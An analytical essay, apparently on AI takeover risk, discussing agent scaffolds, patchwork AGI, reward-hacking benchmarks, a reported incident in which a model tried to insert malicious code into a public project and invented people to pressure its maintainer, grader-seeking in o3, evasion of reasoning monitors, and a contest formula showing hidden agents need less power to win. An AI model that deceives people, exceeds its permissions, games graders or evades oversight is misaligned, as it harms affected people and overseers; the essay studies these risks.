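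*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general one. Gaps like this can reflect how badly a scaffold suits the task. In one study that Liu and Han discuss, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A poor scaffold can evidently make a capable model look weak, but scaffolds that give a weak model the results of a strong one are much harder to find.

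Shah's expectation about simpler software also fits the coding results. The survey reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. A far more elaborate scaffold scored only 77.6% with Opus 4.5.

### Competence, goal-directedness and training

A system's higher score may reflect greater competence rather than greater goal-directedness, and Everitt and colleagues' test with blocks helps to separate the two. In the earlier example, a model found the tallest of three blocks only 60% of the time, because it measured one and guessed about the others. A program that made it measure all three would raise its success to about 86% without giving it any new ability. The combined system would be more goal-directed, because it would make fuller use of what the model could already do. A better measuring tool that was right 99% of the time would increase competence,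 raising the highest achievable success rate to about 97%. If the model still measured only one block, it would miss much of this gain.

A developer could instead train the model to measure every block without a reminder. The model would then also do this in other scaffolds, at least to some extent. Researchers who compare only final scores usually can't tell these three changes apart.

Some results suggest that scaffolding can make a model more competent while giving it less freedom to act as an agent. According to the survey, developers reported that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 23.2% of coding tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which *Mingbird* (2026) describes as deliberately narrow. GPT-4o seems to have done better when the software made more of the decisions, though this was not a controlled comparison.

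Scaffolding can also change how readily a system acts without making it more successful. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares the same models in different scaffolds. On one group of cases, switching the model GLM to a different scaffold cut failures caused by acting too early from 66% to 29%, but raised failures caused by not acting at all from 1% to 37%, leaving the total almost unchanged.

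A plan can make a system less flexible. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. METR's researcher wondered whether the model was reluctant to untick items on its list. Starace found some evidence in the other direction, since scaffolds with separate planning recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions. A strongly agentic system has to be able to recover from mistakes, but recovering from a failed search is much less demanding than finding a new route when people are trying to block it.

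Access to tools can let a model complete a task in ways the builder did not intend. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of their trials. They needed only an internet connection to do this, not extra persistence or memory. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet.

Scaffolding also affects whether a system follows rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a model from the Qwen family handled 93.6% of banking cases correctly when the software included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. Scaffolding had no significant effect on another model, so a safeguard that works with one model may do little for another.

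Developers now train models for the scaffolds they will run in, which complicates all these comparisons. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in a different one, while models without that training varied far less. Agentic skill of this kind depends partly on the model and partly on how well it fits the scaffold.

A sufficiently capable model can also build much of the software itself. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote maze-solvers, planners and persistent notes for individual games. For one game, it started with a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting how patrols would move. A user of such a model needs to provide little more than the goal, a computer and permission to continue.

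### Can weaker agents combine into a strong one?

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, agent A receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. Agent B finds news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures, and agent D runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have produced.

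They see economic reasons for such networks to grow. Businesses often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model, and scaffolding makes agents more specialised by building in knowledge of one field. Shared protocols let agents from different companies find and use each other's skills. Agents can also exchange information very quickly, and a coordinator can deal with every member without layers of managers.

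The change could be gradual, or sudden when someone introduces a better coordinating program. Tomašev and colleagues think it might even happen without a coordinator, if agents can buy the skills they lack. Some members of the group might be people, hired for narrow expert work or physical tasks while the AI agents set the objectives.

A survey that examined each agent separately could therefore miss a strong agent made up of weak ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

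However, the financial example shows agents combining their skills, which is only part of strong agency. The goal comes from whoever asked agent A for the report, and if agent A gives up, the other three have no reason to finish. Companies pursue goals for decades because boards, contracts and salaries keep their members working towards them, and a group of AI agents would need something with a similar effect. A coordinator that stored the goal, noticed failures and reassigned the work could have that effect, but it would need to be a fairly good planner. Without such a coordinator, the network might be more like a market, which achieves things no trader could achieve alone but does not plan them.

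Groups of agents also add new ways to fail. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists three: agents may understand the task differently, agree too early and so hide mistakes, or spread errors by reusing each other's results. If five agents each do their part correctly 90% of the time, all five will succeed only 59% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and nobody checks the work.

Combining roles has had mixed results in tests. Starace tested a scaffold in which the same model acted as planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, the scaffold beat the plain loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 built an operating system with more than 1,000 subagents, which is a more impressive case of coordination. But one of the strongest available models directed that project, so it doesn't show that many weak models could do the same.

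### Would readable goals make these agents safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that scaffolding could greatly reduce the risk of losing control. They use the term "language agents" for systems like the residents of Smallville. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and the program uses those sentences to decide what the agent does. People can therefore read what the agent is trying to do, and a simpler AI system could check for plans to seek power.

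They also think that written goals avoid some common failures of training. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. They could tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and a model like GPT-4 wouldn't count flipping the brick as doing that. Similarly, an agent that knows keys are only useful for opening chests has no reason to keep collecting them once every chest is open.

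To illustrate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimates for his last four premises. Assuming that AGI is built, these give

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

for the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment. In their more optimistic calculation, language agents cut two of these factors tenfold: the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the chance that power-seeking leads to human disempowerment. They also halve the chance that some systems seek power, which brings the total to about 0.05%. A more modest set of reductions gives 1.9%. These figures show how much the conclusion could change if readable goals worked as they hope, but they are not measurements of how well readable goals work.

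The argument assumes that the written goal controls the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that a future model might secretly develop its own goals and write plans to serve them. They reply that the model would not know its answers were controlling an agent, and could pursue a long plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

This reply suits the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. Developers now train models to use tools and work through long tasks, and the instructions in Claude Code and Codex make the model's role fairly obvious. This training can bring back the problem of badly chosen rewards, even when the user states the goal in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw part of this, warning that developers would invest more in reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse than agents trained that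 way.

The memory has also become harder to read. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, the model carries forward notes that people can see. On the adapted setup, it also keeps reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the adapted setup also summarises old material, and OpenAI may be able to read what ARC Prize cannot. But a builder who wants the best results has a clear reason to choose the less readable version. Even GPT-6 Astra's visible notes were partly in a compressed algebraic shorthand it had made up for the games.

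Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal its bad plans either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, TheZvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. But he thinks monitors that also see its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal may therefore be more useful as design advice than as a description of the agents companies now sell. They suggest improving agents' memory and tools without greatly improving the underlying model's reasoning, and using a model such as GPT-4 to grade plans before the agent acts. A developer could still follow this advice, but the agent would perform somewhat worse.

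Readable goals give less protection against a user who wants something dangerous. As Kirk-Giannini describes it, the philosopher Inchul Yum objects that making AI systems easier to align also makes them more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original argument was only about humans losing control of AI. That is a fair defence of the argument, but if a user tells an agent to make money by any means, that user may be the only person who ever reads the goal.

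### Who decides how many strong agents there are?

Scaffolding supports the reply because it lets people other than a model's developer decide to build an agent. A company might sell a model mainly for answering questions, and a customer could add a loop, a memory and an internet connection. *Mingbird* describes a scaffold for small open models that run on a user's own computer, so some users don't need a company's continued permission.

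But a scaffold can't give these users every ability. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own machines, and these solved between 10 and 20 of the 45 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which they reached through Anthropic's service, solved 36 to 38. Both Qwen models were fairly small, and larger downloadable ones may do better. Still, somebody who wants a frontier agent will usually need a frontier developer's model. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor its use and cut off access.

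If 100,000 users build agents from one model, those agents will probably be aligned or misaligned together, like other copies of a model, so they don't add 100,000 independent chances of misalignment. But each user chooses the agent's goal, its tools and how closely to supervise it. More users therefore raise the chance that somebody sets a reckless goal much more than the chance that the model has a dangerous goal of its own.

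## Do the most agentic systems pursue goals nobody gave them?

An AI agent can act against people's wishes in the course of a job they gave it, or because it has an aim of its own. Suppose an agent booking a hall for the village choir falsely tells the owner that the choir is a charity, to get the price below £400. This is misconduct within a task, because the agent is still pursuing its user's goal and has no reason to go on lying once it has the booking. If it also copied the treasurer's bank password and kept it for later, that would suggest a lasting drive for power, which is much closer to what a takeover requires.

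The reply requires at least one system that is both strongly agentic and badly misaligned. The reply would be much weaker if the methods that make agents more capable also reliably made them behave better.

### How often do models cheat?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* explains as pursuing a better score instead of the task's actual goal. A coding agent might change the tests rather than fix the program. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

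GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the strongest agents available, so the most capable agents need not behave worst. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how much it cheats.

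If so, an AI system can be strongly agentic without misbehaving, which is good news for anyone who wants capable agents that follow rules. But the reply requires only one system that is both strongly agentic and badly behaved, and bad conduct occurs in models from Google and xAI, which have a great deal of computing power, as well as in hobbyists' models.

The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in October. Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on it, Gemini and DeepSeek 75%, and Grok 78%. Gray Swan's own rankings change when it measures something else. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Attackers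 succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Such a model can easily end up pursuing a goal its user never gave it, though here the goal comes from an attacker.

### The July 2026 incident

We can learn little about how far an agent will go from how often it cheats. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

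Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models did nothing of the kind in their 44 combined runs.

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI says it did all this to complete the task. A mistake in some prompts led it to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

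Strong agency made this misconduct much worse, because the same disregard for people does more damage in a system that keeps finding new things to try. Grace's reflex-driven house-tidier might break a vase, but it would never look for a person to deceive when its usual method failed. So agency may affect how serious misconduct is even if it has little effect on how often it happens.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the run from a point shortly before the attack, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, this did not make the attacks less frequent, even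 though the model often said that an attack would be harmful.

It is less clear what the model believed. In its reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated, and used this to justify continuing. Anthropic (2026) found the same pattern in four other incidents it assessed, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It calls the pattern "biased reasoning" and pairs it with recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the most worrying of these incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model barely changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

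Training seems able to reduce the problem. When Anthropic simulated one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real case.

### Is there a lasting drive for power?

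There is now strong evidence that AI systems misbehave within tasks, but very little that they have a lasting drive for power. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The agents worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run and kept trying to solve the exercise, except when they tried to end it.

AISI's incident comes a little closer. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run therefore helped misconduct in another, which an agent with longer-term goals would also want. However, the agents were all working on the same challenge.

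METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, as one would expect from an agent that was protecting a secret long-term plan. (It might also have lacked the skill or the opportunity.)

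AISI also tested directly for sabotage by giving three older Claude models opportunities to undermine research, and found none. It cautions that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. That possibility limits what such tests can show, but it isn't evidence of a hidden motive, because a model without one would also commit no sabotage in these tests.

The distinction between misconduct and a drive for power becomes less comforting as tasks get longer. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5's only goal was to finish an exercise that lasted about a day. If a user told an equally reckless agent to make a company as profitable as possible over five years, it would have a use for money, influence and staying switched on throughout, even without a goal of its own.

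### Learning to please the grader

Developers may also give models a goal by accident. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually produce the same behaviour.

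Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Their method works like this:

1. They write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the model's developer or users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader likes double quotation marks in code and the developer likes single ones.
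2. They train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe them.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If the model doesn't care what the grader wants, swapping the preferences shouldn't shift its behaviour towards what the grader prefers. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy an example. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, but on three of four sets of tasks, the results for the model trained to please users pointed slightly towards the grader.

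They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against the developer, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

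In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task it could complete only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
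|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compare such rates by their odds, p/(1 − p), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68.

Training can evidently produce a goal that nobody intended, and more training can strengthen it. But this evidence comes from unfinished versions of an older model, and safety training might have changed the result. The increase was also clear on only some kinds of task, and it was small and uncertain on ordinary programming exercises.

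Models that have learned to cheat also appear to follow graders' preferences more. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, swapping the preferences moved behaviour an average of 33 percentage points towards what the grader preferred. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original model and 15 in the reward-hacking version.

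Reward-seeking is broader than misconduct within one task, because the model carries the same aim from task to task. But it isn't necessarily a drive for power. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, and be fairly easy to manage as long as the grader approved of the right things. Or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. In the second case, it would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders no longer had power over it. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader wants. Even a model that valued approval for its own sake might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of whatever gives out the rewards.

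These results make low cheating rates harder to interpret. When the researchers told models what a grader and a user each preferred, some models recognised the test. GPT-5.5 submitted the code the user would like, apparently because it thought it was being tested. A cheating rate of 0.8% could therefore come from a model that has little tendency to cheat, or from one that is good at recognising tests.

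### Steady aims or a hot mess?

A misaligned system is much less likely to take over if it can't keep to a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being inconsistent. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

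The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

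In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. This is probably the best experimental support for the critics, and it fits Grace's doubt that incoherent systems will reliably make themselves coherent. They also argue that very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to optimising one fixed thing, so we shouldn't expect a model to do this without a lot of effort from its developers.

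However, developers make that effort because customers want agents that finish long tasks. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent usually can't do this in the real world because it can't undo its actions and start again, but a scaffold that catches mistakes can have some of the same effect. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training goal was close to the intended one. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The late version of o3 looks like an example, since its broken promises depended so strongly on what it thought the grader wanted.

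There is also a problem with applying the measure to rare disasters. Give each run a score of 1 if the agent does something terrible and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of terrible runs. The average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

An agent that plotted with complete single-mindedness in one run out of 100 and behaved perfectly in the other 99 would score 0.99, which means almost completely incoherent. By the same calculation, Mythos 5 would score about 0.79 for its 43 runs in AISI's exercise, although it pursued its plan very persistently in its worst run. Inconsistency between runs doesn't prevent one copy from carrying out its own plan, though it makes it harder for many copies to carry out a shared one.

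### Would a misaligned agent want that much power?

Thorstad says no one has shown that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, a claim he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit".

One common argument for this is that alignment is difficult, so developers will probably build misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, an agent would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. The usual examples of goals going wrong, such as the robot with the Lego bricks, come from simple systems, and language models understand people's wishes much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would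 give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The other main argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one reached by being switched off and the other three by staying on. In 18 of the 24 possible rankings of these states, the best state requires staying on, so an agent with a randomly chosen ranking would resist being switched off three times out of four.

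Thorstad makes three objections to this. The first is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent could want to stay on so it can save whales.

Second, the counting is easy to manipulate. Suppose the designers add 96 more states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep for ever. There are now 100 states, and a sheep-counting state comes first in 96% of the possible rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep. If a sensible agent would instead see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

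Third, training doesn't choose goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her.

These objections succeed against the claim that a typical capable agent would try to take over, but the best answer to them is that the reply doesn't need that claim. Thorstad defines catastrophic goal pursuit as a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad observes that very few people seek total control over humanity. But a few have sought a great deal of control, and some of these atypical people did enormous damage.

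The July incident also weakens the argument from GPT-4o's answer. Mythos 5 often stated that an attack would be harmful, but it attacked anyway. Moral understanding evidently doesn't guarantee restraint in a system that is trying hard to finish something.

Still, this answer shows only that a power-seeking agent is possible. Thorstad can ask why training would produce even one agent with values that extreme. The incidents don't explain why, because Mythos 5 disregarded other people's interests for the sake of a task and showed no wish to rule them. Proponents can partly respond with Carlsmith's point that a slight preference for power could be enough if taking it were easy. The agent's values could then be much less extreme, but the argument would depend more on how vulnerable the world is.

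### Rare failures in very many runs

If one exception is enough for a takeover, average behaviour is a poor guide to the risk. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about 80,000 of 10 million similar tasks, though nearly all of these cases would be minor. But small tests can't show that serious failures are rare enough to ignore. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. An agent with no failures in 1,000 runs could therefore have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million runs.

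An average can also hide a very high rate in unusual circumstances. Suppose one run in 100,000 reaches a situation like the one where Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays. The average rate of attacks would be less than one in 100,000, even though the model would usually attack in that situation.

The rate of incidents in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in about 24,000. It then came across a fourth incident, involving a single run, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That makes seven runs, or one in about 69 million, but fewer than 2% of the 481 million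 transcripts showed any sign of internet access. The failures also weren't independent. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for the fictional target and attacked it.

Each failure can do more harm even as failures become rarer. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients can end up in more danger because the guide takes them to more dangerous places.

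All of these figures concern misconduct within tasks. No attempts to gain lasting power have been recorded. If the 481 million transcripts were typical of future use, and if the search would have found any such attempt, the true rate would probably be below one in 160 million. But neither assumption is safe, because future agents will be more capable and have more opportunities, and a search that starts with signs of internet access would miss a model that was waiting for a better moment.

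## What would a few agents need to take control?

A strongly agentic system that wants power still has to take it from billions of people and whatever other AI systems they use. When proponents say that a few agents are enough, they may mean that a handful could win as they are, or that a handful could multiply and grow stronger until they could win. The first claim is much easier to doubt.

### Where human power comes from

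Grace thinks humans dominate other species because they share discoveries and cooperate, whereas many arguments for takeover risk begin by attributing that dominance to greater intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American living today. Alice could need a whole day of hard work to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from overseas. Intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but nearly all of it was the intelligence of other people, who shared their small discoveries and saved them up over generations. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and other ways of cooperating with strangers.

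A person twice as clever as anyone else would not have technology twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to the total. They could only buy a larger share of the same technology. Grace therefore expects a somewhat superhuman system to make, at most, a large contribution to a particular research project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the legendarily clever John von Neumann working on it. Expecting a single system, somewhat cleverer than a person, to invent even better weapons by itself confuses what one human can do with what a society can do.

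She notes an exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but none can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity can't solve one either, however many such mathematicians it has. The first AI system to solve one would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would surpass all of human society at that task.

Much depends on how far this exception extends. A few agents are at a severe disadvantage if taking control mostly requires a lot of ordinary work, such as building factories and running supply lines, but a single agent might be enough if it requires one idea that no human can have, such as how to break into every important computer network.

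An AI system would also need access to what society knows. It can read the internet, but people learn a lot by working alongside each other, and even a factory's owner may not be able to write down all the knowledge used there. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will still be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so this may not hold them back for long. But she sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman system to build up a private stock of technology than for a household to do so. The system or its owners would sell its work, and everyone could use the results. An AI system that writes advertisements might slip in something that serves its own aims, but it would gain power slowly that way.

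### Does the cleverer side win?

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence usually overcomes other advantages. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all bring power too, and an AI system might start with little of any of them.

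The comparison of elephants with gnats proves little, since elephants would gain nothing by controlling gnats. Comparisons between people are more relevant, though one could object that all humans have nearly the same intelligence. Grace answers that human ability in chess varies widely, since programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but took about four decades to reach world-champion level, in 1997. More recent systems have improved much faster, however, for example in programming.

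Some tasks leave little or no room for superhuman skill. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. If persuasion and strategy are like this, superhuman ability would give an agent little advantage. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in general, but considers the question open. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the argument for takeover risk only requires some tasks to have such room, and that taking over the world is one that does. They expect most readers to agree and do not defend the claim further.

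People would also have advanced AI tools. The smaller the gap between an agent and a person with good tools, the slower any loss of control would be, and the easier to reverse. A commenter on Grace's essay objected that if an AI is better than a human, then two AIs working together are better than a human working with an AI. The AIs probably would be ahead, but the objection doesn't establish by how much. Grace herself expects agents to do best in rapidly changing strategic situations, and a struggle for control could easily be one.

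Another of her reasons for doubt is that people have mostly kept corporations under control, even though corporations pursue goals, do things far beyond any individual's ability, seek power, and don't share all of humanity's values. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It contains relatively few people, and because they only partly share its aims, poor coordination greatly limits what it can do. An AI model that can copy itself might escape both limits.

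### Superpowers and supercapabilities

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several "superpowers" an AI system might have, including hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and technology development. As Drexler points out, an agent has a superpower in Bostrom's sense only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that only has to be enormous by present standards.

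The ability to find every flaw in a bank's software within an hour would have been a supercapability in 2019, when Drexler was writing. A hostile agent with a system that could do this might have a hacking superpower if nobody else had anything close to it. But the agent would have no special power if every bank had already used a similar system to repair the flaws in its software, even though the agent's own abilities would be the same.

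Drexler thinks superintelligence would reliably produce supercapabilities, but that superpowers also require one agent to be far ahead of all the others. He finds such a lead hard to imagine in a world where many groups do AI research, because their total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any one system. Developers can also train and run the same design many times, so other systems would be as capable as the dangerous one.

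Takeover probably requires less than a superpower in Bostrom's sense, though the reply would be much harder to defend if it did require one. A small group of officers can seize a country whose population could easily overpower them, provided that most people don't resist. Similarly, how much power a few agents need depends on how much of its strength the rest of the world actually uses against them.

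### A contest with invented numbers

Economists use a simple kind of formula to study contests such as wars and lobbying. Let A be the share of the world's resources that the agents control, and D the share that others use to oppose them. Let e be how much the agents achieve with each unit of resources, compared with their opponents. The agents' chance of success is

(eA)^m / ((eA)^m + D^m),

where m sets how sharply an advantage decides the result. A side that is twice as strong wins two times out of three if m is 1, and four times out of five if m is 2.

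Suppose the agents control 1% of the world's resources and everyone else uses the other 99% against them. The agents have even odds only if they are 99 times as effective as their opponents. If they are ten times as effective, which would still be remarkable, their chance of winning is about 9% when m is 1 and 1% when m is 2.

But people are unlikely to use everything they have against the agents. Most countries spend a few per cent of their income on their armed forces, and they might spend much less on a threat they did not recognise. If people use 1% of their resources against the agents, D is 0.0099, and the agents need an effectiveness of only about 1 for even odds, which means being about as good as humans at using what they have.

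| Agents' effectiveness | Share of others' resources used against them | Chance of success, m = 1 | Chance of success, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| 99 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% | 99% |

In this model, a hundredfold fall in opposition helps the agents as much as a hundredfold rise in their effectiveness. Grace's point that one clever system adds little to a whole society is therefore most reassuring if the society notices the threat and responds with much of its strength. If an agent can stay hidden while it prepares, proponents may not need to assume that it has almost magical abilities.

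The formula treats all resources as alike, although an agent with 1% of the world's wealth in computers would be much more dangerous than one with the same wealth in farmland. It also holds A and D fixed, but agents could use small gains to win more, and a visible attack would bring out more defenders. It leaves out repeated attempts. With a 1% chance each time, 69 independent attempts would give the agents even odds of succeeding at least once, though people would surely respond after the first few. Nor does it account for attack taking fewer resources than defence in some areas and more in others. Finally, it assumes that one side always wins outright, which excludes a stalemate or a bargain.

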